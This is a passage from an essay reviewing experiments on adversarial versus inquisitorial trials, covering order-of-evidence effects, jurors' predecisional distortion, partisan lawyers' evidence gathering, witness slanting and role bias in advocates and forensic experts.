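Thibaut and Walker themselves argued in 1978 that inquisitorial procedure is better at finding facts because, as Sevier explains, one investigator can follow a single strategy for gathering information. They still preferred adversarial procedure for legal disputes, even those over who committed a crime. But members of the public in Sevier's experiments saw "whodunit" murder cases as far more about truth than justice. For such cases, at least, anyone who defends a procedure because it reduces bias would also have to show that it doesn't reduce accuracy.

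Even a judge with no leaning can reach skewed decisions if the parties supply skewed material. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, modelled a court that chooses between two interpretations of the evidence, each built by an interested party. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains its party more if it does. The court's decisions favour the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely to be true, and this bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits the evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared an adversarial court, where the parties are better informed, with an idealized inquisitorial court, which is neutral. The adversarial court decided from the most favourable evidence on each side, and the inquisitorial court from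 the average of what it found. Neither was better in all circumstances. Both results come from mathematical models of simplified courts, but they show that removing a judge's leaning is only part of getting the answer right.

### A trial about a filmed event

Damaška proposed an experiment that would measure accuracy directly. The researchers would write a script for a crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and film it. They could watch the film repeatedly and list every fact a viewer might observe. Other people would watch the film closely and serve as witnesses. The researchers could also plant a false witness to see how far a lie distorts the outcome.

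Some of the judges would first see film clips that gave them a specific idea of what usually happens in such situations. Each judge would then sit alone and hear the case under one of the two procedures:

- In the inquisitorial version, the judge would ask each witness for a narrative and then question him. She could bring together witnesses who contradicted each other, and she might have a file summarizing what each had seen. No lawyers would ask questions.
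- In the adversarial version, the judge would listen while skilled lawyers examined and cross-examined the witnesses. Each lawyer would prepare his own witnesses beforehand and try to prove one side of the case.

Afterwards the judges would submit detailed findings of fact instead of a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and the researchers would check these against their list. Because one procedure might bring out more facts than the other, Damaška wanted to compare accuracy only on the facts that both had covered. This would make the comparison fair in one sense, but it would hide any advantage a procedure gained by uncovering more facts. Researchers could separately report how many facts each procedure uncovered.

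The plan addresses most of his own objections to the 1972 experiment, because the judges would have real facts to find, one group would investigate actively, and everyone's findings could be right or wrong. But if the filmed event followed the pattern in the clips, the biased judges might do better simply because their expectation was true. The researchers would also need a second film in which events departed from the pattern, so that they could measure how well each procedure works when the expectation is true and when it is false.

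Finding suitable participants would also be difficult. Damaška expected American researchers to struggle to find judges who could question witnesses well, and continental researchers to struggle to find lawyers trained in cross-examination. An unskilled participant could make either procedure look worse than it is.

The proposed test also gives up some of the control that made the 1972 experiment informative. Its two versions differ in who asks the questions, whether the judge has a file, and whether lawyers have prepared the witnesses. If one version produced more accurate findings, the researchers would not know which of these differences was responsible. They would need further experiments that changed one feature at a time, for instance by giving the same file to judges who question the witnesses and to judges who only listen.

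## Leanings that form during the hearing

The students in the 1972 bias experiment got their expectation of guilt from the experimenters before they heard any evidence. Fuller worried more about a theory that the judge forms herself as the evidence comes in. If she settles on one early, the side that speaks first should benefit, because she hears everything else with that side's theory in mind. Psychologists call an advantage for evidence heard first a *primacy effect* and an advantage for evidence heard last a *recency effect*.

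### Who speaks first, and where the strong facts go

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli studied the order of evidence in *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), and Thibaut and Walker returned to the subject in chapter seven of their 1975 book. The researchers varied which side spoke first and whether each side presented its facts from weakest to strongest or from strongest to weakest. If the first side ends with its strongest facts and the second side starts with its strongest, for example, the best evidence from both sides falls in the middle of the hearing.

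Participants heard a list of separate facts and rated the defendant's conduct as they listened, on a ten-point scale where higher numbers meant more lawful. In *Ordering Proof*, the law professor Mark Spottswood (2015) gives the average ratings for the two most extreme arrangements. The average was 6.77 when the prosecution opened with its strongest facts and the defence closed with its strongest, and 3.5 when the order was reversed. Changing the order was therefore enough to move the average across the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

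That gap combines two advantages, because the second speaker both spoke last and ended on their best facts. But the recency effect also appeared in other arrangements. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) report in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that it was significant in three of the four conditions.

Thibaut and Walker attributed the second speaker's advantage to the decision maker's "suspension of commitment and a heightened receptivity to the subsequent presentation". On this view, the recency effect is a side effect of the open mind that Fuller wanted. A judge who decides too early favours the first speaker instead. The two biases can cancel out, so if the order makes no difference to the verdict, the judge may be even-handed or may have both biases.

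This affects who should speak last. If speaking first and speaking last are both advantages, a court can balance them by giving one to each side. American criminal courts give both to the prosecution, which opens the case, calls its witnesses first and gives a final rebuttal after the defence's closing argument. German law guarantees the defendant the last word. That protects him if what the court hears last influences it most, but not if the court made up its mind much earlier.

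### Open minds or short memories

Spottswood doubts that the recency effect came from suspended judgment. A long list of unconnected facts is hard to remember, and the participants gave their ratings immediately. In a memory experiment by Fergus Craik, people recalled more than 90 percent of the words at the end of a list, about 65 percent of those at the beginning and about 40 percent of those in the middle. When other researchers added a break of ten or thirty seconds before the test, the advantage for the last words disappeared but the one for the first words remained. Jurors usually wait longer than that, because the judge instructs them on the law before they deliberate.

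Some later mock trials support the memory explanation. In 2005, Costabile and Klein found a recency effect, but most of it disappeared once they adjusted for what each juror remembered. In 1982, Donald Pennington had a judge sum up the evidence before the verdict, as English judges do, and found a primacy effect.

Rating guilt repeatedly may also have contributed. In 1998, Kerstholt and Jackson asked some mock jurors to judge guilt after every piece of evidence and others only at the end. The first group showed a recency effect. The second showed a primacy effect, unless they had first read background information that gave the defendant a motive, in which case evidence of innocence helped him more when it came last. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that whether the defence should present its evidence first or last may depend on whether the jurors already expect guilt.

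Engel and colleagues tested the order of evidence and early leanings together. Their participants read about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. The incriminating evidence included an eyewitness and a car like the defendant's at the scene. The best evidence for the defence was that someone saw him soon after the theft in a place that was hard to reach so quickly. Participants saw each item only once. Halfway through, the researchers asked some of them which verdict they were leaning towards.

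The second of their two studies had 332 participants. The regression results imply these percentages:

| Order of the evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Convicted, after stating a leaning | Convicted, with no halfway question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating evidence first | 61 | 33 | 28 |
| Mixed | 27 | 45 | 41 |
| Exculpating evidence first | 12 | 58 | 55 |

The participants most inclined to convict halfway through were the least likely to convict at the end. Stating a leaning did not significantly affect the verdicts. The first study, with 221 participants, compared only the first two orders. Its verdicts differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Participants did, however, think guilt significantly less likely when the incriminating evidence came first.

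Engel and colleagues conclude that giving the defendant the last word would help prevent false convictions. However, in the version of the case they chose, the combined evidence put the probability of guilt above 99.9 percent. If that figure is right, most of the acquittals were mistakes, and hearing the defence's evidence last roughly halved the share of people who reached the correct verdict. Damaška described this trade-off between false convictions and total errors.

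### How a leaning changes the reading of new evidence

The order of evidence affects the final verdict, but that effect doesn't show how jurors interpreted each item as they heard it. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, studied this directly in 2001. They were looking for *predecisional distortion*, people's tendency to read new evidence as favouring the option they already lean towards. Earlier research had found it in consumers choosing between products.

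In the first experiment in the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 126 students judged a civil case and 122 judged a criminal one. They first watched a twenty-minute video, made for real jurors, that told them not to form "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read the background, both sides' opening arguments and a series of witness affidavits. As they read, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win. The second experiment used 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse.

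To measure distortion, researchers need to know how someone with no leaning would rate the same evidence. They usually find out from a control group whose members rate each item separately, with the names and circumstances changed so that no overall preference can form. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) explains that an item's distortion is the difference between a person's rating and the control group's average. It is positive if the difference favours the option that was leading just before the item appeared, and negative if it favours the other option.

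The table below works through one imaginary juror's ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly suggests not guilty) to 9 (strongly suggests guilty).

| Illustration: item | Control average | Juror's rating | Leading verdict before the item | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 7 | None | Not scored |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6 | Guilty | +0.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5 | Guilty | +0.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3 | Guilty | +0.4 |
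| 5 | 5.5 | 4 | Not guilty | +1.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 6 | Not guilty | −1.0 |

The fourth item is strong enough to change the juror's mind, even though she slightly underrates it. From then on, a rating below the control average counts as positive distortion, because it favours her new leader. Her average distortion over the five scored items is 2.6 ÷ 5 = 0.52. A juror can therefore distort the evidence and still abandon her first impression.

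Carlson and Russo found some distortion in 75 percent of the students and 85 percent of the prospective jurors. These shares are less striking if any average above zero counted, because random variation in the ratings alone would put about half of people above zero. The size of the distortion is more informative. It was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and it grew with a person's confidence in the leading verdict. The researchers suggested that the prospective jurors arrived with stronger beliefs, which made them confident earlier.

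One objection is that earlier evidence can properly change the meaning of later evidence. A juror who knows that the defendant had a motive may be right to take an ambiguous phone call more seriously than someone who reads about the call on its own. The calculation would count this as distortion. But the objection can't explain all the findings from outside the courtroom. The clearest counterexample in *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of the research, is a choice between two apartments. Both sometimes had the same feature, such as a newly renovated interior, and people still rated that information as favouring the apartment they already preferred.

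DeKay also reports that changing the order of information typically moves 20 to 30 percent of people from one option to the other, usually towards the option that looked better at the start. The swing in the safe case was about as large but went the other way. One possible reason is that in many of the choices DeKay covers, the opposing information was a single item among several, which is easy to explain away. Jurors in the safe case heard nearly all the evidence for one side in a block at the end. Engel and colleagues still found that their participants' ratings of the evidence had shifted towards the verdict they chose. So people can distort evidence to fit their current view and still be swayed by what they heard last.

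### Two sides and an early leaning

Carlson and Russo's jurors had both parties' opening arguments before they read the first affidavit, but most still interpreted new evidence in favour of the side they were already leaning towards. This is a problem for Fuller's claim, because hearing two sides evidently doesn't stop people from leaning towards one too soon.

Hearing two sides might still reduce the distortion. The experiment didn't include jurors who heard the case from a neutral presenter or investigated it themselves, so we can't tell whether they would have distorted the evidence more. The jurors also read the evidence alone, with no advocate to object when they undervalued some of it.

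Some explanations of the 1972 result assume that people become more critical when they know a source is partisan. Marshall (2015), in the master's thesis *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, tested this with 301 people recruited online, who judged an embezzlement case with six pieces of evidence. One strongly favoured the prosecution, one strongly favoured the defence, and the four between them were neutral. Half the participants learned which side had supplied each item. If the assumption were right, they should have distorted the evidence less, but they distorted it towards the first strong item just as the others did.

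A label on a written statement is a weak substitute for a prosecutor in the room, so this doesn't rule out an effect of live advocates. Marshall also found that the order did not change the verdicts, so a distorted reading of the evidence won't always produce a different verdict. About 74 percent of the participants acquitted, and she suggests that this general reluctance to convict may have hidden any effect.

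### What might help the juror

Carlson and Russo recommended that jurors delay any overall judgment for as long as possible. They suggested adding a pretrial instruction that tells jurors to avoid even a slight leaning, and cited unpublished evidence that people can greatly reduce the bias once they know about it. But their students had already watched a video with similar advice.

Postponing a stated verdict may not help either, because people seem to form a leaning whether or not anyone asks for one. In the safe case, people who had to name a leaning halfway through reached much the same verdicts as people who did not. When Miller and colleagues removed the questions about current preferences from an experiment with 223 participants, the participants' final choices did not change significantly. Spottswood describes experiments by Dan Simon in which people shifted their view of the evidence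 even when Simon asked them to put off deciding, or when they didn't know they would have to give a verdict.

Miller and colleagues gave 515 students four similar decisions in a row. The distortion shrank a little with practice but was still significant in the fourth decision. In another experiment, with 214 participants, keeping all the earlier information on display made the distortion worse, apparently because it reminded people why they preferred the leading option. The choices were hypothetical and involved things like gambles and medical treatments, but the second result is a reason to test whether transcripts and notes make jurors fairer before assuming that they do.

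Paying people to be accurate has not removed the bias either, according to DeKay, and thinking harder does not reliably remove it. In a 1990 mock trial by Saul Kassin and colleagues, participants watched an ambiguous interrogation video between the two sides' arguments. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were swayed more by the first argument, and the others by the last. Those who enjoyed it may have worked harder to fit the video into the theory they already had.

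More specific exercises seem to work better. DeKay describes a study by Carlson and Pearo in which people considered detailed descriptions of the options' features before they began to choose, and the distortion disappeared. A court could try something similar by asking jurors how much weight an eyewitness or a partial alibi deserves in general, before they know which side it helps. This may not be enough, though. Participants in the safe case had already rated similar clues in everyday stories, including one about who brought flowers for a colleague, and their views still shifted during the trial.

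Another exercise has the juror argue against her own view. Spottswood cites a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who found that actively considering the opposite hypothesis reduced some forms of confirmation bias. Fuller wanted the second advocate to do something close to this for the judge, but here the juror has to do it herself.

Grouping the information by option may also help. In a consumer experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, an early advantage for one product no longer affected the final choice when people saw everything about one product on one page and everything about the other on the next. Adversarial trials already group information by side to some extent, but so did both forms of hearing in the 1972 bias experiment, so grouping can't explain the difference between them.

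Spottswood would change the hearing instead of relying on the juror. A neutral person, such as the judge in a jury trial, would describe the dispute in place of the lawyers' opening statements. That person would also propose an order for the witnesses, with neutral ones first and strongly partisan ones later, and the lawyers would still examine and cross-examine them. The mixed order in the safe case produced a conviction rate between the two extremes, which offers some support for the proposal but doesn't show that the middle rate was the most accurate. A biased person in the neutral role could also favour one side throughout the trial. Spottswood proposed trying the procedure in a random selection of federal districts and comparing the verdicts, costs and litigants' satisfaction with those under the usual rules.

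## How opposed advocates change the evidence a judge receives

In the experiments on bias and on the order of evidence, the researchers decided which facts the participants would hear. In an adversarial trial, the lawyers decide, and each can leave out facts that hurt their client. Equally open-minded judges could therefore receive quite different evidence under different procedures. American lawyers have usually seen this as an advantage of their system, arguing that a lawyer who wants to win will look harder for evidence. Lind and colleagues tested this theory in 1973.

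### Buying facts about a tavern fight

The participants were 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in the case of Adams, who stabbed his friend Zemp in a tavern. They took part two at a time in separate cubicles, and neither knew what the other was doing. Each student had five opportunities to buy as many or as few facts about the fight as they liked from the experimenter. Facts cost points, and each extra fact cost more than the one before, much as a lawyer finds obvious witnesses more easily than others. The students believed that their pay would depend partly on how many points they had left. After both finished buying, each chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

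Half the students were *client-centred* advocates. They worked for one of the two men and expected more money if he won. The others were *court-centred* advocates, whose job was to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also told each student which of these roles the opposing lawyer had. Finally, they controlled how good the student's case looked: 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought were favourable. (For court-centred pairs, who had no client, the researchers picked one of the two men arbitrarily and counted the facts that favoured him.)

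The table shows how many facts the students bought on average. Each figure comes from eight or ten students.

| Student's role and opponent's role | 25% favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-centred, facing court-centred | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Court-centred, facing client-centred | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Client-centred, facing court-centred | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
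| Client-centred, facing client-centred | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |

Client-centred advocates bought significantly more facts than court-centred ones only when three quarters of the facts they found were against them. When the case was balanced or strong, the two roles did not differ reliably. The largest contrast was between client-centred advocates with a weak case and a partisan opponent, who bought 27.5 facts, and court-centred advocates whose opponent was also court-centred, who bought 19.0.

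Lind and colleagues attribute this to the students' different goals. A court-centred advocate can stop buying facts once she has a stable view of what happened. A client-centred advocate needs enough favourable facts to win, so if only one in four is favourable, she has to buy many.

The extra effort on one side added little to the total number of facts bought. In an uneven case, two client-centred advocates bought 44.5 facts between them (27.5 and 17.0), and two court-centred advocates bought 42.5. In a balanced case, the client-centred pair bought slightly fewer than the court-centred pair. Pairs of every kind passed on between 18 and 20 distinct facts to the judge on average, with no reliable difference between them. So the experiment does not support the claim that partisan lawyers bring out more of the evidence, although it suggests that they divide the search differently.

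### How the weaker side gains ground

The advocates differed much more in what they passed on. Court-centred students gave the judge nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while client-centred students left out almost everything that hurt their client. The researchers paired students and combined their presentations to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers.

| Evidence the pair found | Two court-centred advocates passed on | One of each passed on (client-centred side first) | Two client-centred advocates passed on |
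|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

When only one advocate was client-centred, that advocate's client always gained. Even a strong case improved, from 75–25 to 88–12. The researchers thought such a system might suit a country that wants to give criminal defendants a constant advantage. West German criminal courts worked roughly this way.

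Two client-centred advocates left a balanced case balanced, but they made an uneven one look closer than it was. We can reproduce this result by assuming that each advocate passes on every favourable fact and nothing else. The advocate with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about 6.9, were favourable. The advocate with the strong case bought 17.0, and three quarters of them, about 12.8, were favourable. The weaker side then supplies 6.9 of the 19.7 facts the judge receives, or 35 percent, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. If both advocates had bought the same number of facts, the judge would have received a 25–75 split, however selective they were.

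The shift therefore depends on the weaker side searching harder than the stronger one, and there is little evidence that it does. Judging by the significance level that Lind and colleagues report, an average based on eight students could easily be off by two or three facts. If the true averages were 25 and 19.5 instead of 27.5 and 17.0, the same calculation would give a split of about 30–70.

The researchers also had to assemble the pairs afterwards from students with matching roles and facts, because the students' opponents were not always present. This produced eight client-centred pairs in the uneven case and only five in the balanced one. The matching probably did little harm to the comparison, since students in separate cubicles could not respond to each other anyway. But real lawyers do respond to each other, and one who learns that the other side has found three new witnesses will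 probably keep investigating.

Diamond and Zeisel also questioned how well the experiment reflected legal practice, because each student had one case, whereas a public defender or an ordinary civil lawyer has many. A lawyer with a weak case may seek a settlement or a plea bargain and spend the time saved on a case she can win. Diamond and Zeisel suggested giving each participant several cases of varying strength, which would show whether unfavorable evidence makes lawyers work harder on a case or shift their time to others.

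Some defence lawyers don't look at evidence they could easily obtain. National Affairs summarizes research on felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, where prosecutors shared their evidence through digital platforms that recorded who opened it. A substantial number of defence lawyers never opened it. The rate varied with the county, the seriousness of the charge, the type of file and the lawyer's experience. These records don't show how the same lawyers would have behaved if someone had paid them to help the court, but they suggest that a partisan role is not enough to produce a thorough search.

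Both sides in the experiment also paid the same prices for facts, but outside the laboratory, one party may find evidence much easier to get. *Evidence as Partisanship*, a sociological study of where legal evidence comes from, argues that litigants differ systematically in their ability to attract it, partly because people are more willing to testify for some litigants than for others. If witnesses avoid the party with the weak case, that party's extra effort may only make up for this disadvantage.

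### When the first evidence is misleading

Lind and colleagues thought the shift towards the weaker side could be a benefit, because the first evidence in a case may be unrepresentative. They called this *sampling error*, a term from statistics. If the police happen to speak first to Zemp's friends, three quarters of the early evidence may be against Adams, even though the full evidence would be evenly balanced. Client-centred advocates reduce this distortion, which court-centred advocates pass on to the judge.

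The same shift misleads the judge if the early evidence was representative. The researchers acknowledged this drawback in a footnote, writing that "the full strength of the favored party's claim will not be evident". The next table uses their results to compare the two possibilities, with errors in percentage points.

| Percentage of facts favouring the weaker side | True share | Share found | Court-centred pair passes on | Error | Client-centred pair passes on | Error |
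|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence was misleading | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 36 | 14 |
| First evidence was accurate | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 11 |

The client-centred pair reduces the error by 11 points in the first row and increases it by 11 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities and every point of error matters equally, partisan advocates help only when uneven evidence is misleading more than half the time. This threshold is lower if large errors matter more than small ones. With squared errors, for example, it is about 22 percent.

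How often that happens depends on how much evidence there is and how people found it. Suppose the facts in a balanced case turn up at random. If a lawyer finds twenty facts, the chance that five or fewer favour her client is about 2 percent. If she finds eight, the chance that two or fewer do is about 14 percent. The students bought about twenty facts, and bad luck alone should seldom produce a 25–75 split among that many. A one-sided investigation is a more likely cause, because an investigator who speaks only to Zemp's friends can collect many facts without getting closer to the truth.

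The experiment did not include a misleading first sample that further search could correct. A student with a weak case who kept buying facts still found that about one in four was favourable. The evidence looked more even only because the weaker side had more facts to select from.

A real search could do better than this. If the first 19 facts are 25 percent favourable through bad luck, and the next 8.5 are 50 percent favourable because that is the true share, the weaker side ends up with about 9 favourable facts instead of 6.9. If the other side still presents 12.8, the judge receives a 41–59 split, compared with 35–65 when the case really is weak. The extra search therefore gives the judge some information about whether the case is weak or the early facts were unlucky. But a court-centred investigator who searched for as long would find the same facts, so the benefit comes from the longer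 search, and partisanship is only one way to motivate it.

The researchers described the shift as a bias "in favor of the underdog", who may be either party. If most of the evidence suggests that Adams acted in self-defence, the prosecutor has the weak case and searches harder for evidence, which helps to convict Adams. The shift is therefore not a reason to think that adversarial procedure protects innocent defendants. In the model in *Adversarial Decision Making*, the side with the less likely account also gains an advantage, but by exaggerating more rather than by searching harder.

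### What a partisan opponent does to disclosure

Students acting as client-centred advocates were slightly more forthcoming when they believed the other lawyer was also working for a client. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation from 0, if the judge received the same mix of facts the student had found, to 1, if the student had tilted the mix as far as possible. These students averaged between 0.81 and 0.88 when they believed the other lawyer was working for a client, and between 0.94 and 0.97 when they believed that lawyer was helping the court. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected a contest to make people more secretive.

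They suggested that the students had deceived themselves. A student who badly wants to win may misread an unfavourable fact as helpful and pass it on. In support, they reported a correlation of −0.60 between the score and the student's estimate of how many of all the facts were favourable. Students who overestimated the strength of their case tended to give the judge more facts that hurt it.

Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might have been sensible to disclose damaging facts, because a fact the other side will reveal anyway may do less harm if the client's own lawyer mentions it first. For this reason, defence lawyers often ask a client about his criminal record before the prosecutor can. Either explanation would account for the rise in disclosure when the opponent was partisan, but only the researchers' gives an obvious reason why the students who disclosed more also overrated their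 case.

A lawyer who admits bad facts because an opponent will expose them is behaving as defenders of the adversarial system hope, but one who admits them by mistake may make other mistakes, including some the opponent can't correct, such as advising a client to reject a good settlement.

### Witnesses who lean towards the lawyer

The facts for sale in 1973 were fixed statements that a student could leave out but not change. Damaška had warned that a witness's account, however, may change when the witness prepares with a lawyer.

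Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies with psychology undergraduates. Fifty-two students in the first study and 51 in the second watched a film of a fight. A different student, playing either an adversarial or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each witness. A week after seeing the fight, the witnesses testified about it. In both studies, witnesses interviewed by an adversarial lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client.

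Sheppard and Vidmar had other participants, who knew nothing about the interviews, listen to the testimony and judge the case. The slant also affected these participants' views of the facts and of who was responsible for the fight.

The lawyer's personality mattered a good deal. Sheppard and Vidmar measured *Machiavellianism*, a readiness to manipulate other people, and adversarial lawyers who had little of it often obtained testimony that was unfavourable to their own clients. So the role alone did not reliably slant testimony, at least among students with no legal training. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to be more persuasive in such interviews, which would make their results an underestimate. They also accepted that real procedures may contain safeguards their simulation lacked. Cross-examination is an obvious candidate, but it works best against witnesses who know they are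 shading the truth, and a witness who has talked to a lawyer may sincerely remember the fight a little differently.

Being called by one side may be enough to bias a witness's testimony, even without an interview. In a 1983 follow-up, Vidmar and Laird told people who had seen an incident which side was calling them to testify. The witnesses' testimony leaned towards that side.

### Lawyers who come to believe their case

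Fuller's argument doesn't require an advocate to believe what she says. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) tested whether people with legal training can argue a case without being persuaded by it. The participants were 391 students in his classes at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument about whether two fund managers had broken the law by trading on inside information that reached them through a chain of people. One student argued for the government, one for a fund manager, and one acted as the judge, with roles assigned at random.

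After the argument, the students predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win in the real court. About 50 percent of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued against it and 40 percent of those who had acted as judges. Most of the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. The gap was about the same in one semester when students had their roles for five days.

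The two groups had seen the same material, so their average predictions could not both be right, though nobody can say which predictions were. The gap does not mean that every student was biased, because, as Spamann points out, a difference of 30 percentage points is compatible with 70 percent of the students being unaffected by their role.

In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been playing an advocate and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among those who didn't. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. More demanding exercises have done better. In a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which Spamann cites, people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and this eliminated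 the bias. Those participants were playing the parties to a factual dispute, so the exercise might not work as well for lawyers arguing about the law.

The legal scholar Dan Simon argues that the problem is general. His 2025 review, *The Adversarial Bias*, proposes that playing an adversarial role shifts people's reading of the evidence, beliefs about the case, motives and emotions toward the side they represent. *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which merely assigning people to opposite sides had such effects. Participants also assumed that their opponents' views were distorted in the opposite direction, and Simon and colleagues think these two tendencies together make conflicts worse.

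At trial, the other side can answer a lawyer who believes too much in her own case, but many important decisions come earlier, when nobody can answer her. Simon and Melnikoff (2024), in *Zeal Spillovers*, asked lay people to act as prosecutors and found that the adversarial role skewed their decisions about whether to seek an indictment and their judgments before a plea negotiation. Lay people may be easier to influence than experienced prosecutors. But a prosecutor decides alone whether to seek an indictment, so Fuller's defence of partisanship, which depends on a second advocate and an undecided judge, doesn't apply to that decision.

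### Experts who score the same file differently

Courts expect expert witnesses to be impartial even when one side is paying them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are, under unusually realistic conditions, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on tests for assessing sexual offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of cases. According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, 118 people attended the training. The final experiment included 108 of them.

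When the experts came back some weeks later, each met a real lawyer. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all received the same four files. They scored each offender on two standard tools for estimating the risk of reoffending.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defence experts if the scores are normally distributed. The gap was larger on the instrument that leaves more to the scorer's judgment. Not every expert was biased, but UVA Health reports that most pairs of opposing experts differed by more than chance would explain.

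The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the gap can't have come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of actual cases show partisan patterns but not what causes them. Real lawyers can also pick experts who already agree with them, so experts on opposite sides of a real trial may disagree even more than those in the experiment.

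Later results have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant believed that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them, and learned the hirer's view from a letter and a phone call. They then rated how credible the child's statement was and listed the evidence they found most important.

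The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. In choosing evidence, experts hired by the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement than those hired by the victim's lawyer, but the difference of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1 was only just significant. Experts hired by the court fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Half the participants had used a structured method that required them to compare every piece of evidence with three rival explanations, but this made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same hiring letters, only one of which produced a bias.

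The effect on experts may be stronger when the evidence is unclear, which is also when a judge most needs an expert. A 2016 study by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, found more partisanship when the evidence had problems that an expert could either stress or play down.

### Omitted facts and altered ones

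Some of these distortions should cancel out. Suppose a neutral expert would give an offender a risk score of 20, and working for one side shifts an expert's score 3 points in that side's favour. The prosecution's expert says 23, the defence's says 17, and a judge who averages them gets 20. If the defendant can't afford an expert, the judge hears only 23. If she suspects bias, she could subtract something from that score, but she would have to guess how much, and some experts are not biased at all.

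The two sides' influences are less likely to cancel out with witnesses. If only one person saw a fight, whichever lawyer finds him first can influence his memory before the other lawyer meets him. The other lawyer can present a fact that the first left out, if she can find it, but she can't recover what the witness would have said if nobody had prepared him.

This makes the adversarial system's trade-off between more searching and slanted testimony look worse than the 1973 experiment alone would suggest. Partisan advocates searched harder only when their case was weak, and the extra searching helps the judge only when the early evidence is misleading. Slanted testimony can mislead her whether or not anyone searched harder. Still, the extra searching could decide the case for an innocent defendant whom the police have investigated carelessly, because a court-centred lawyer might be satisfied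 with the file and stop looking.

The two effects arise at different stages, so a court may not have to accept both. It could let each side search for evidence as hard as it likes but record every important witness's account before either lawyer interviews him. The lawyers might still influence his testimony at trial, but the judge could compare it with his original account.

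## Judges who read the file and question witnesses themselves

A court that records every witness's testimony before the lawyers talk to him has something close to the case file that continental judges use. The file helps a judge notice when a witness changes his story. But she usually reads it before the trial, and Fuller thought that a judge who leads the inquiry tends to settle on a theory too early. The students in the 1972 experiment had no file and asked no questions, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether Fuller was right.

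### From the file to the verdict

In Germany, a case goes to trial only if a conviction looks more likely than an acquittal, so the judge has some reason to expect guilt before she opens the file. The file then gives her an account of what happened. She chooses her questions with that account in mind and may interpret the answers in light of it too.

Take Damaška's example of a driver on trial after a fatal accident, and suppose the file suggests that he was speeding. The driver says that he was going at a normal speed and swerved to avoid a child. If the judge thinks the two accounts equally likely, these are the effects of two questions she could ask the bystander:

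| Invented figures: question | Chance of "yes" if he was speeding | Chance of "yes" if he swerved for a child | Probability of speeding after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you hear the brakes? | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Did you see a child in the road? | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A judge who is thinking about speed will probably ask about the brakes. A "yes" should raise her confidence in the file's account only from 50 to 53 percent, because a careful driver would have braked too. If she treats it as strong support, she has misread the answer. Even if she weighs it correctly, she has missed a question that a defence lawyer would have asked and that would have told her much more.

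She may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the bystander's statement is three times as likely if the driver is guilty as if he is innocent. If she starts from even odds, the statement should raise her estimate of the probability of guilt to 75 percent. If she reads it in the file, hears the bystander repeat it in court and treats the two as independent, her estimate rises to 90 percent.

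### Judges with and without the file

Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, published experiments in 1983 in which judges who had read the file before the hearing convicted more often than judges who had not.

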